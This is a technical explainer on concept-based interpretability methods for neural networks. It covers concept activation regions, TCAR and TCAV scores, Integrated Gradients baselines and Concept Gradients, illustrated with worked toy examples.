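Crabbé and van der Schaar use the Gaussian kernel with scikit-learn's default settings, C = 1 and γ = 1/(dV). Here d is the number of latent dimensions and V is the variance of all the latent points' coordinates, pooled across dimensions. For the four animals, d = 2 and V = 1, so γ = 0.5, the value used above.

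This default adapts to the layer. If all the latent coordinates have the same mean, γ times the average squared distance between two randomly drawn examples is 2. A pair at that distance has a similarity of e⁻² ≈ 0.135, regardless of how many dimensions the layer has. With a fixed γ of 0.5, almost all similarities in a wide layer could be practically zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend choosing a kernel by fitting several and comparing their accuracy on held-out examples. They did this with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using concepts such as "loop" that apply to several digits. Matérn kernels, like the Gaussian, depend only on distance, but they can have a sharper peak at zero. One fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse than the Gaussian on new ones. The Gaussian was often the best choice in their experiments.

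They also varied the number of examples for the MNIST concepts, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy levelled off above about 200 examples per side, and they advise users to keep collecting examples until this happens.

The figure of 200 comes from simple images, and a concept with a rare cluster may need more examples. If one cluster contains 1% of the positive cases, a random sample of 200 positive cases includes two from that cluster on average, but has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none. Missing the cluster would barely lower held-out accuracy, because it makes up only 0.5% of a balanced test set. Users who know that a concept takes several forms can reduce this risk by deliberately sampling each one.

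Tuning the settings may bring little benefit. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on an Inception-v3 network trained to recognise 200 bird species, with visual attributes such as wing colour as concepts. For each concept, they used an optimization program to tune the kernel type, width and error penalty. The program repeatedly fitted an SVC to some of the examples, measured its accuracy on the rest and used the results to choose the next settings. In the network's second-to-last layer, both the tuned and the default classifiers averaged 93% accuracy.

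They conclude that accuracy does not depend heavily on the settings in this case. But the default width already adapts to the data, so the experiment shows that the default worked well for these concepts and gives little evidence of how a badly chosen width would perform. scikit-learn's *RBF SVM parameters* warns that a Gaussian SVC is very sensitive to γ.

The density and the SVC can also have different widths. When Crabbé and van der Schaar use the density to explain individual inputs, they tune its width separately, with 1,000 trials, so that its sign separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Crabbé's published code also tunes the density's width separately, after fitting the SVC. The SVC may therefore place a point near the boundary inside the region even though the density there is negative.

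This tuning also needs held-out examples. With a very narrow kernel, each example is similar only to itself, so the density has the correct sign at every example used to compute it, even if the labels are random.

### Kernels that are too narrow or too wide

The four animals are too symmetrical to show why the kernel width matters. For any γ, their density is a positive factor times sinh(2γu) sinh(2γv), so the region is always the same two quadrants.

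A narrow kernel can make the region include a mislabelled example. Suppose the 100 positive examples in a larger sample are 50 tigers, 49 zebras and a lion behind a fence, which the user has mistaken for a striped animal. The 100 negative examples are 50 lions and 50 cows. The mislabelled lion is at (1, −1), the other lions are all at distance 0.3 from it, and the remaining animals are at their usual corners. With γ = 0.5, the density at the mislabelled lion is 0.144 − 0.487 = −0.343, so it is outside the region, along with the other lions. With γ = 100, its similarity to each of the other lions falls from 0.96 to 0.0001, and the density there becomes 0.01 − 0.00006, which is positive, so the region now includes a small separate area around the mislabelled lion.

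As the kernel narrows further, the nearest example dominates the density. The region then consists of every point whose nearest example is positive, so each mislabelled or unusual example determines whether the points closest to it are included.

An SVC overfits in a similar way. Keerthi and Lin study groups of unequal size and find that, with a very narrow kernel and a large enough C, the SVC assigns the smaller group small islands around its examples and the larger group the rest of the space. When the concept sets are equal in size, the bias approaches zero and small irregularities determine which group gets the space between the islands. Nearly every example becomes a support vector, which also removes the SVC's computational advantage. In a related result for a variant of the SVC, *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases* (Ikeda, 2006) shows that the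 solution is close to the examples' centre of gravity when the examples are almost perpendicular in feature space, as they are with a very narrow kernel.

When the kernel is very wide, exp(−γd²) is approximately 1 − γd² over the whole range of the data, and the density becomes

ρ(h) ≈ γ[2h · (m₊ − m₋) + constant],

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean latent points of the positive and negative examples. Unless the means coincide, the boundary is approximately a hyperplane perpendicular to the difference of means, so the method turns back into a simple linear CAV.

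Moving the tiger slightly, from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), shows this. With γ = 0.5, the density at the zebra is 0.37, almost the same as before. With γ = 0.001, it is −0.0004, so the zebra falls outside the region for "stripes" even though it is one of the positive examples.

For the SVC, the effect of a wide kernel depends on C. Keerthi and Lin show that if C stays fixed while the kernel widens, the classifier eventually assigns the whole space to the larger group. If C grows in proportion to 1/γ, the classifier approaches a linear SVC. They conclude that after a thorough search over kernel width and C, there is no need to try a linear SVC separately. With such a search, the region method includes the linear one.

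### Rotating and rescaling the latent space

The same network function can have many different latent spaces. For example, we can rotate every latent point and add a step that rotates it back before the rest of the network processes it. If τ is the rotation, g becomes τ∘g (g followed by τ) and l becomes l∘τ⁻¹. The output for every input stays the same, so ideally the explanation should too.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that it does for radial kernels, which depend only on the distance between two points. The Gaussian and Matérn kernels are radial. The proof covers any isometry, which is a map that preserves distances, such as a rotation, reflection or shift.

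An isometry preserves every distance and therefore every kernel value. The concept density is an average of kernel values minus another average, so each input keeps its density. The latent points enter the SVC's dual problem only through the kernel values, so the weights and support vectors stay the same, and so does the bias, which depends only on these and the kernel values. Each input therefore keeps its score, and the new region is the old one moved by τ.

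This guarantee is useful, but regions share it with linear SVCs. The width of a linear SVC's margin is a distance, so the SVC gives an equivalent boundary after an isometry.

The proof also requires γ to stay the same, and the software's default doesn't ensure this. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of all four animals leaves every distance unchanged, but it raises the pooled variance V from 1 to 26, which lowers the default γ from 0.5 to 0.019. Four symmetrical points would still keep their region, but the region might change with uneven data. Fixing γ in advance, or setting it from the distances between examples, avoids the problem.

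Rescaling a single coordinate causes a more serious problem. Suppose the next layer computes 3h₁ + 5h₂ from the latent point (h₁, h₂). If we divide the first coordinate by 4 and change the formula to 12h₁ + 5h₂, the network gives the same output for every input. In many networks, we can do this by changing only the weights and biases. For a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, we divide the incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiply the outgoing weights by 4.

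Suppose one positive example is at (2, 0), one negative example is at (0, 1) and a new photograph is at (0, 0). With only two examples, both the density and the SVC assign a point to whichever example is closer. The photograph's squared distance is 4 to the positive example and 1 to the negative one, so it is outside the region. After the rescaling, the positive example is at (0.5, 0) and its squared distance from the photograph is 0.25, while the negative example's is still 1. The photograph is now inside the region, although the network treats it exactly as before. With γ = 0.5, the density at the photograph changes from −0.47 to 0.28.

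scikit-learn notes that support vector machines are not scale invariant and strongly recommends scaling the data first, for example by giving every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The fitting algorithm that Crabbé and van der Schaar give has no such step. Adding it would cancel any rescaling of individual coordinates, but it would sacrifice the invariance under rotation, because a rotation mixes the coordinates and the standardization would then stretch the data along different axes.

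One could go further and transform the data so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the distances independent of any invertible linear change. This requires more latent points than dimensions, so 400 concept examples would not be enough in a 2,048-dimensional layer, although unlabelled inputs could supply more. It would also magnify directions in which the network's activations hardly vary, which may be mostly noise. So a concept region always depends partly on a choice of distance, which the network's inputs and outputs don't determine.

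### Far from all examples

At (10, 10), far from all four animals, the concept density is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. A Parzen window classifier would still label this point "striped" because the value is positive. But the size of the density shows how weak the evidence is, which the SVC's label doesn't.

Far from the examples, every kernel term is close to zero, so the SVC's score is almost exactly b. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this to show when the positive region of a Gaussian SVC is bounded. If b is negative, all distant points fall outside the region, so it is bounded. If b is positive, they all fall inside, so it is unbounded. If b is zero, the result depends on the examples, as with the four animals, where the region consists of two infinite quadrants.

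Even a small bias b can determine the label of a point at a moderate distance. In the hard-margin example, the point (3, −3) is in the lion's quadrant and has a score of −0.02. If b were 0.1 instead of 0, the score would be 0.08 and the point would count as striped.

The sign of the bias depends on how the two groups are spread out. Consider an extreme case with n examples on each side. The positive examples are practically identical, while each negative example has almost no similarity to any other example. Each negative example has the same weight α, and its score must be −α + b = −1. The positive examples have a total weight of nα, so their score must be nα + b = 1. Solving these two equations gives

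b = −(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is −0.99 for n = 200. The region is then a bounded patch around the positive examples. Swapping the two groups makes the bias +0.99, and the region becomes the whole space except for a patch around the negative examples.

A compact concept with random photographs as negative examples is likely to resemble the first case. But a concept with many scattered clusters could resemble the second if its negative examples are all alike, for instance if the user collects many kinds of striped object but only cows as unstriped examples. An unfamiliar input could then count as striped because it doesn't look like a cow. Varied negative examples make this less likely.

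Mendes Júnior and colleagues change the optimization so that the bias is always negative, which makes the classifier reject distant points. This is a reasonable default for "stripes", but it would be arbitrary for a pair such as "indoors" and "outdoors", where neither label is the natural default for an unfamiliar picture. Another option is to add the two averages in the concept density instead of subtracting them. For the four animals, the sum is 0.74 at the origin, where the examples are nearby but evenly balanced, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ at (10, 10), where no examples are nearby. A user could leave inputs unlabelled when this sum is very small.

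## Scores and input maps computed from a concept region

A fitted region labels every input as inside or outside, and the concept density gives each one a number. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the labels to compute scores that summarise many inputs, and the density to map which parts of a single input matter to the concept.

### The TCAR score for a class and a concept

The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples whose latent points lie inside the concept region:

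TCAR = |g(Dₖ) ∩ Hᶜ| / |Dₖ|,

where Dₖ is the set of examples of class k. To compute it, we pass each example through g, get its label from the SVC and count the ones inside.

Suppose a user has fitted regions for "stripes" and "savannah" and applies them to ten photographs:

| Image | Class | Inside "stripes" | Inside "savannah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zebra | yes | yes |
| 2 | zebra | yes | yes |
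| 3 | zebra | yes | no |
| 4 | zebra | no | yes |
| 5 | zebra | yes | yes |
| 6 | tiger | yes | no |
| 7 | tiger | yes | no |
| 8 | lion | no | yes |
| 9 | lion | no | yes |
| 10 | lion | no | no |

Four of the five zebras are inside the stripes region, so the TCAR score of "stripes" for "zebra" is 0.8. The score is 1 for "tiger" and 0 for "lion". The scores of "savannah" are 0.8 for "zebra", 0 for "tiger" and 0.67 for "lion".

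The score counts the SVC's mistakes along with its correct labels. If a share p of the class really shows the concept, then on average

TCAR = p × (hit rate) + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate).

A small TCAR score is hard to interpret without the region's error rates on held-out examples. For example, if a region correctly classifies 93% of images with the concept and 93% of images without it, and 2% of a class shows the concept, the score will be about 0.93 × 0.02 + 0.07 × 0.98 = 0.087. This is more than four times the true share, and most of the images counted don't show the concept.

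### The score for two concepts

Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a score for a pair of concepts over any set of examples D:

TCAR(1, 2) = |g(D) ∩ H¹ ∩ H²| / |g(D) ∩ (H¹ ∪ H²)|,

where H¹ and H² are the two regions. This is a Jaccard index, the number of examples in both regions divided by the number in at least one. In the table, images 1, 2 and 5 are in both regions and every image except the tenth is in at least one, so the score for "stripes" and "savannah" is 3/9 = 0.33.

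Unrelated concepts also overlap, so we need to compare this score with the one expected by chance. Each region contains six of the ten images. If membership in one were independent of membership in the other, we would expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of images in both and 84% in at least one, for a score of about 0.43. The observed score is lower because the striped animals in this table are on the savannah slightly less often than chance would suggest.

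The index also can't reach 1 when one concept is a special case of a broader one. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's labelling of handwritten digits, 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 have a loop, and those five plus 3 and 5 have curvature. With perfect regions and equal numbers of each digit, the score would be 5/7 = 0.71. The share of loop images that lie in the curvature region would be 1, which shows more directly that every digit with a loop also has curvature.

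### Presence and influence

TCAR and TCAV scores are both shares of a class's examples. A TCAR score is the share that lie where the concept is present, while a TCAV score is the share for which the class output rises as the latent point moves along the concept's vector.

| Value | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | nearly all the examples are in the region | the concept usually raises the class output |
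| 0.5 | half the examples are in the region | no consistent effect |
| Near 0 | almost none are in the region | the concept usually lowers the output, or has no effect |

A concept can be present in every example of a class without influencing the output. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h₁ for hoofed animals and h₂ for stripes, and the stripes region is h₂ > 0. The output for "hoofed animal" is 3h₁. If all the hoofed animals in the test set are zebras at (1, 1), the TCAR score of "stripes" for this class is 1. But moving a zebra to (1, −1), outside the region, leaves the output at 3.

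TCAR can't detect this because its formula contains the feature extractor g, the region and the examples, but not l, the part of the network that turns latent points into outputs. Replacing l with any other function would leave every TCAR score the same. Grouping the images by predicted class instead of true class would involve l, but only in choosing which images to count.

A concept can also influence a class whose examples never show it. Suppose the output for "lion" is h₁ − 5h₂ and all lions have h₂ = −1. The TCAR score of "stripes" is 0, but the network still uses the absence of stripes to recognise lions, since raising h₂ by 0.1 would lower the lion output by 0.5.

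TCAV uses the output layer, but it also handles the hoofed animals badly. The vector for stripes is (0, 1) and the gradient of the output is (3, 0), so the sensitivity is zero for every zebra. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, TCAV counts zero the same way as a negative sensitivity. The score is therefore 0, and a user would probably conclude that stripes count against the class. In practice the vector is estimated from a finite sample and might be (0.01, 1), which gives every zebra a sensitivity of 0.03 and the class a score of 1. With (−0.01, 1), the score would be 0 again. More examples make the vector more accurate, but the score can still switch between 0 and 1 depending on the sign of a tiny error.

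Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much TCAV and TCAR scores vary when the random examples change. One of their networks predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they used "male" and "female" as concepts. They fitted a curve to the variance as the number of examples grew, to estimate the variance that would remain with unlimited examples. For TCAV with linear SVCs, the remaining variance was between 0.05 and 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. For TCAR it was at most 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07. TCAV scores based on the difference of means were also steadier, with a remaining variance of about 0.02 or less. TCAR's stability is useful in practice, but it comes partly from leaving out the output layer, whose near-zero sensitivities make TCAV unstable.

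### Mapping a concept back to the input

A feature attribution method divides a function's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Researchers usually apply these methods to a class output, but Crabbé and van der Schaar apply them to F(x) = ρ(g(x)), the concept density at the input's latent point. For "stripes", the resulting map shows which pixels bring a photograph closer to the striped examples and further from the unstriped ones.

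Any attribution method that works on a function with a single output could be used here. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline x̄, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the input x. With a black baseline, this means gradually brightening the photograph from nothing.
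3. At evenly spaced points on the line, compute the gradient of F with respect to each feature.
4. Average each feature's gradients and multiply the result by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, the feature's total change.

The attribution of feature i is therefore

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line).

In the example of the four animals at the corners of a square, suppose each input has only two features and g leaves them unchanged, so inputs and latent points are the same. With γ = 0.5, the tiger at (1, 1) has a density of 0.374, and the baseline, the origin, has a density of 0. With four steps, the gradients for the first feature are 0.169, 0.259, 0.234 and 0.117, which average 0.195. The feature changes by 1, so its attribution is also 0.195. By symmetry, the second feature has the same attribution.

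The two attributions add up to 0.389, close to the tiger's density of 0.374. With enough steps, the match becomes exact. This property is called completeness:

a₁ + a₂ + … = ρ(g(x)) − ρ(g(x̄)).

Completeness holds because each small step along the line changes F by the sum of every feature's gradient times its change, and the steps add up to the whole difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove it for concept densities by noting that the density is a function with a single output, so any method that is complete for such functions is complete for the density. Completeness can also be used to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend adding steps if it doesn't match.

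Using only the gradient at the input would be faster, but it can fail for the most typical examples because the density is flat at its peaks. In the four-animal example, a tiger at the peak near (1.2, 1.2) has a density of 0.397 but a gradient of almost zero, so a map of the gradient would be blank. Integrated Gradients avoids this by also counting the gradients along the path to the input.

A positive attribution means the feature raises the density relative to the baseline, which is not always enough to put the input inside the region. If the baseline's density is −0.3 and the photograph's is −0.1, the attributions sum to +0.2 although the photograph still resembles the negative examples more. Like TCAR, the map doesn't depend on the output layer, so for the hoofed animals, a map for "stripes" could highlight the zebra's coat even if the coat doesn't affect the output.

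Integrated Gradients also loses a guarantee when applied to a concept density. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same result for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement for a class output, but two such networks can have different latent spaces and therefore different concept densities. Rescaling one latent coordinate and compensating in the next layer can turn a negative density into a positive one, as in the previous section. This would change the concept map but not the map for the class output.

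### Why the maps use the full density

The SVC's label is a step function, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist. On a path from an unstriped baseline to a zebra, every pixel would therefore get an attribution of zero even though the label changes from 0 to 1, so completeness would fail.

A density built only from the support vectors often gives vanishing attributions. Suppose a zebra lies deep inside a cluster, at distance 0.5 from an ordinary example and 3 from the nearest support vector, and γ = 2. Its similarity to the ordinary example is 0.61, but its similarity to the support vector is only 0.000000015. If the baseline is also far from the support vectors, completeness still holds, but the pixel attributions sum to almost zero. The SVC's score before the step is smooth, but it also depends only on the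 support vectors, so its gradients can vanish too.

The full density makes it more likely that some example lies nearby. The density can still fall to almost zero for unusual inputs, or for most inputs if the kernel is too narrow. With scikit-learn's default width, two examples at a typical distance have a similarity of about 0.135. If γ is ten times larger, this falls to about 0.000000002. Tuning the width by the density's sign doesn't prevent this, because densities of 0.000000002 and 0.4 have the same sign.

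Vanishing attributions can be hard to notice in an input map because plotting software often rescales the colours so that the largest value looks bright. Reporting the densities of the input and the baseline next to the map would show how large a difference there was to explain.

### How the baseline changes the map

Completeness holds for every baseline, but the total and its division among the features both depend on which one the user picks. These are the exact attributions for the tiger at (1, 1), whose first feature distinguishes big cats from hoofed animals and whose second reflects the background:

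| Baseline | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (0, 0) | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.374 |
| Lion (1, −1) | 0 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Cow (−1, 1) | 0.748 | 0 | 0.748 |
| Zebra (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tiger differs from the lion only in its background, so the background accounts for the whole difference in density. Being a big cat accounts for the whole difference between the tiger and the cow. The zebra is as striped as the tiger, so there is no difference in density to explain.

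The scores also depend on the path. Instead of moving in a straight line from the origin, we could change the first feature and then the second. The density stays at zero until the second feature changes, so that feature would get the full 0.374. Reversing the order would give the full amount to the first. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

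For real data, Crabbé and van der Schaar choose baselines that should contain no information. They use a black image for handwritten digits, a constant zero signal for heartbeats and a heavily blurred copy of each photograph for birds. For the records of prostate cancer patients, they set every feature to zero. Zero is the average for the continuous features because they standardized them. But each categorical feature has a 0-or-1 column per category, and every real patient has a 1 in one of those columns, so the all-zero baseline doesn't match any real patient.

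A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, because xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero for them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that a baseline of any constant colour does the same to pixels of that colour. For example, a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked. This is a particular problem for a concept such as "loop", which needs a white stroke around an empty centre, because the map can highlight only the stroke. If a gap in the stroke breaks the loop, the map can't show that gap as evidence against the concept.

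A flat baseline signal likewise gives no credit to the points where the heartbeat is at zero. A value of zero can also be meaningful, as in Sturmfels and colleagues' example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar would get no credit for the network's prediction of high risk.

Blurring avoids making the map blind to one particular colour, but it favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes. It therefore suits a concept such as "striped wing" better than "white breast". A large white patch may still be whitish after blurring, so that the baseline already contains some of the concept, leaving less for the map to show.

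The choice of baseline can make a large difference in tests on ordinary class outputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines for Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score where higher is better. A zero image scored 0.156, an image of the average colour 0.272 and a blurred copy 0.304. But such tests also use baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the most important pixels and measured how far the class output fell. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them, and they don't name a best baseline.

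One option is to average the maps over many baselines drawn from the training data, which removes the dependence on a single colour but takes more computation. Another is to use a realistic version of the same input, without the property in question, as the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues for this in medical imaging, where black, blurred and noisy images look nothing like real scans. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that training doesn't constrain the gradients on a path through unrealistic inputs.

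For "stripes", a realistic baseline might be the same zebra with a plain coat. The map would then concentrate on what distinguishes a striped animal from an unstriped one, as the concept requires. However, someone has to edit the photograph, and any pixel the edit leaves unchanged gets an attribution of zero, so the map would depend partly on the editing tool.

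## Measuring how a prediction changes with a non-linear concept

TCAR scores and concept maps leave out the part of the network that turns latent points into outputs, so they can't show whether a concept raises or lowers a prediction. TCAV sensitivity can, but it needs a vector, and a region with a curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction to use as one. One solution is to use a different vector at each latent point.

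### A separate vector at each point

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest the gradient of the concept density, ∇ρ(h), which points in the direction where the density rises fastest from h. They call it a local concept activation vector and put it in place of w in the sensitivity formula:

S(x) = ∇ρ(g(x)) · ∇l_k(g(x)).

For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

∇ρ(h) = 2γ × [(average of κ(h, h′)(h′ − h) over positive examples) − (the same average over negative examples)].

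The gradient at h is a sum of terms that point towards each positive example and away from each negative one. If we replace the Gaussian kernel with the dot product h · h′, the gradient at every point becomes the difference between the two groups' means, which is an ordinary CAV.

In the four-animal example, the local version with γ = 0.5 gives non-zero vectors at the tiger and the zebra. The tiger at (1, 1) exerts no pull on itself, the distant zebra pulls it weakly, and the lion and the cow push it away more strongly, so the resulting vector is (0.117, 0.117). The vector at the zebra is the opposite, (−0.117, −0.117), so their average is zero, like the difference of means.

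Using the two vectors separately shows that stripes count in favour of both classes. If the "tiger" output is u + v, its gradient is (1, 1), and the sensitivity at the tiger is 0.117 + 0.117 = 0.234. The "zebra" output, −u − v, has the gradient (−1, −1), so the sensitivity at the zebra is also 0.234. No single fixed vector could give a positive sensitivity for both classes, because their gradients point in opposite directions.

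However, the density measures how closely a point resembles the examples, which can differ from how much of the concept it shows. A tiger at (1.5, 1.5) lies beyond the density's peak near (1.2, 1.2), so its local vector, (−0.139, −0.139), points back towards the peak, and the sensitivity is −0.278. Stripes would then seem to count against "tiger" for this photograph, although it lies well inside the region and has a higher "tiger" output than the original. Crabbé and van der Schaar don't use local vectors in their main experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens with real data.

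### The effect of one unit of the concept

The size of this sensitivity also depends on how steep the density is, which makes concepts hard to compare. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) ask more specifically how much the output changes when the concept increases by one unit.

Let c(h) be a smooth function that gives the amount of the concept at h. A small step δ in latent space changes the concept by about ∇c · δ and the output by about ∇l_k · δ. At the current rates of change, a step raises the concept by one unit if ∇c · δ = 1. Many steps do this, because adding a movement perpendicular to ∇c leaves the concept unchanged. The shortest one is δ = ∇c/|∇c|², and its effect on the output is the Concept Gradient:

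CG(h) = ∇c(h) · ∇l_k(h) / |∇c(h)|².

Choosing the shortest step matters. Suppose the first coordinate is an object's colour, the second is its shape, the concept is colour and the output is colour minus shape. Every step (1, a) raises colour by one unit and changes the output by 1 − a. The shortest step has a = 0, so it leaves shape unchanged and gives the expected answer of 1.

For several concepts, ∇c is a matrix with one column per concept, and the formula becomes

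CG(h) = (∇c(h))† ∇l_k(h),

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse that exists for any matrix. If the concepts' gradients are linearly independent, each row of the pseudo-inverse is the shortest step that raises one concept by a unit and leaves the others unchanged.

Treating concepts jointly can therefore give very different results from treating them one at a time. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Their Concept Gradients are 1 and about 1.09 when computed separately, but −9 and 10 when computed jointly, because the output equals −9c₀ + 10c₁. Both results are correct, but the joint value for c₀ measures the effect of raising c₀ while holding the nearly identical c₁ fixed, which is rarely what a user has in mind.

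### Linear concepts and rescaled coordinates

If the concept is linear, c(h) = w · h + b, its gradient is w everywhere and

CG = w · ∇l_k / |w|².

This is the CAV sensitivity for a vector of length one, divided by |w|. The sign is the same, so a class's TCAV score would also be the same.

The extra division can change how concepts rank against each other. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the output is 0.1x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₁, so the second concept affects the output ten times as much as the first. A hidden layer stores h₀ = 0.01x₀ and h₁ = x₁, and the rest of the network computes the output as 10h₀ + h₁.

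| Concept | Gradient of the concept | CAV sensitivity | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ = 100h₀ | (100, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
| c₁ = h₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The CAV reverses the correct ranking of the concepts because a step of length one along h₀ changes c₀ by 100 units. Concept Gradient gives the correct values.

This correction requires c to be in meaningful units, which is possible for a concept such as temperature. But if the user supplies only positive and negative examples, c is the output of a classifier, whose steepness depends partly on how long and how strictly it was trained.

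Rescaling a layer can also change the Concept Gradient. When the output depends only on the concept, the Concept Gradient is the true derivative in any layer, because ∇l_k is then a multiple of ∇c. But if c = h₁ + h₂ and the output is h₁, the Concept Gradient is 1/2. If we store the first coordinate as a tenth of its value, the gradient of the concept becomes (10, 1) and that of the output becomes (10, 0). The Concept Gradient rises to 100/101, although the network computes the same output. Rescaling changes which step counts as the shortest, just as it changed which points count as close for concept regions. Bai and colleagues list independence from the representation as a goal for future work.

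### Training the concept model and choosing a layer

Users seldom have a formula for the concept, so they need to train a model of it. Bai and colleagues start with a copy of the network they want to explain and retrain part of it to predict the concept:

1. Freeze all the weights except those of the last layer.
2. Train on the concept labels and measure accuracy on held-out examples.
3. Unfreeze the layer before and train again.
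4. Continue until the accuracy stops improving, then compute both gradients at the input to the retrained layers.

If only a final linear layer is retrained, the concept is a linear function of the activations before it, and the method is equivalent to a CAV up to scale. Retraining more layers allows curved boundaries.

Starting from a copy matters because layers often contain redundant information. Suppose two latent coordinates are equal for every real photograph. If the network uses only the first and the concept model only the second, both can be perfectly accurate, but their gradients are perpendicular and the Concept Gradient is zero. Later layers tend to contain less redundant information, so the procedure uses the latest layer that still predicts the concept well.

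The risk is considerable in practice. Bai and colleagues tested concept models with different architectures on the bird photographs described below, this time computing gradients with respect to the pixels. They measured recall@30, the share of an image's annotated concepts that appear among the 30 the method ranks highest. For an Inception-v3 network, recall was 0.87 when the concept model was also an Inception-v3, but 0.54 with a ResNet50 and 0.49 with a VGG16, another image classifier. Recall fell to 0.58 with an Inception-v3 concept model that started from general ImageNet weights instead of the network's own, though that model was also less accurate (92% instead of 97%). The explanation therefore depends on the concept model as well as the network and the concept, and high accuracy alone doesn't make a concept model suitable.

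### How Concept Gradient performed

The preprint includes a small test in which the concepts' true effects are known. The inputs x₀ and x₁ range from −1.65 to 1.65, and the concepts are c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁). The target is 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, so the true effects are 0.3633 and 0.2271 everywhere. Bai and colleagues trained one network, with four hidden layers, to predict the target, and separate networks to predict the concepts. The estimated effects had a mean squared error of 0.0036 with Concept Gradient and 0.0347 with CAVs in their best layer, or typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.19.

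The CAV's disadvantage may come partly from units, since sensitivity per step of latent distance need not equal the effect per unit of the concept. The test is also easy in that both sines rise steadily over the chosen range, so each concept increases in one direction throughout and doesn't form separate clusters as striped animals do.

The main experiment uses CUB, the bird dataset from the earlier tuning test for concept regions, with about 11,000 photographs and 112 annotated attributes as concepts. The preprint's introduction reports that the best recall@30 was 6% higher than for CAVs, and that the average over layers was 30% higher. Its results table, however, gives 0.98 for Concept Gradient and 0.73 for CAVs on Inception-v3, a much larger gap. The conference version, Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, replaced these figures with the following values of recall@30:

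| Network | CAV, per image | Concept Gradient, per image | TCAV, per class | Concept Gradient, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

The score for a class is the share of its images with a positive Concept Gradient, as in TCAV. Each method's figures come from its best layer. On average, Concept Gradient was 7.9 percentage points better for single images and 21.7 points for classes. Picking 30 of the 112 concepts at random would give a recall of about 0.27.

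Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the concept models' higher accuracy, which was 79% compared with 70–73% for the linear classifiers. The squared norm in the denominator made almost no difference. Recall@30 for single images was 0.612 with it, 0.610 when they divided by the norm instead, and 0.601 with no division. For classes, all the versions tied because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. Treating all the concepts jointly lowered recall for single images to 0.345.

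These figures measure agreement with what people see in the bird, which may differ from what the network uses. A method that ignored the class output and ranked concepts by how clearly they appear in the photograph could also score well. Bai and colleagues criticise TCAR for ignoring how the concept and the output interact, but this benchmark can't show that accounting for this interaction makes an explanation more faithful.

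Their medical case has a similar limitation. They trained a network to predict death from the records of 1,700 heart attack patients and used the patients' complications as concepts. Averaged over patients, the Concept Gradient scores were 3.47 for a second heart attack, 3.27 for chronic heart failure and −1.40 for angina after the attack, which broadly fits the medical literature. The CAV score for chronic heart failure was −1.26, and a negative sign is implausible for a condition that often kills. But rupture of the heart muscle had the highest CAV score, 6.52, and a Concept Gradient score of only 1.62. The CAV ranking looks more sensible there, because the literature that Bai and colleagues quote describes rupture as usually fatal. Agreement with medicine is evidence about the network only if the network has learned the medicine correctly.

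### Where the concept's gradient is near zero

Concept Gradient divides by |∇c|², so it is undefined where the concept's gradient is zero and unstable nearby. For example, if we use the concept density of the four animals as c, the Concept Gradient for "tiger" is about 8.5 at (1, 1), about 180 at (1.19, 1.19), just before the peak, and about −170 at (1.21, 1.21), just beyond it. The last two points represent practically the same photograph, that of the most typical tiger.

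The local CAV fails in the opposite way, because its sensitivity shrinks to zero at the peak. Both failures occur even when the calculation is correct. No small step from a peak raises the concept, so the effect of raising it by one unit is undefined there.

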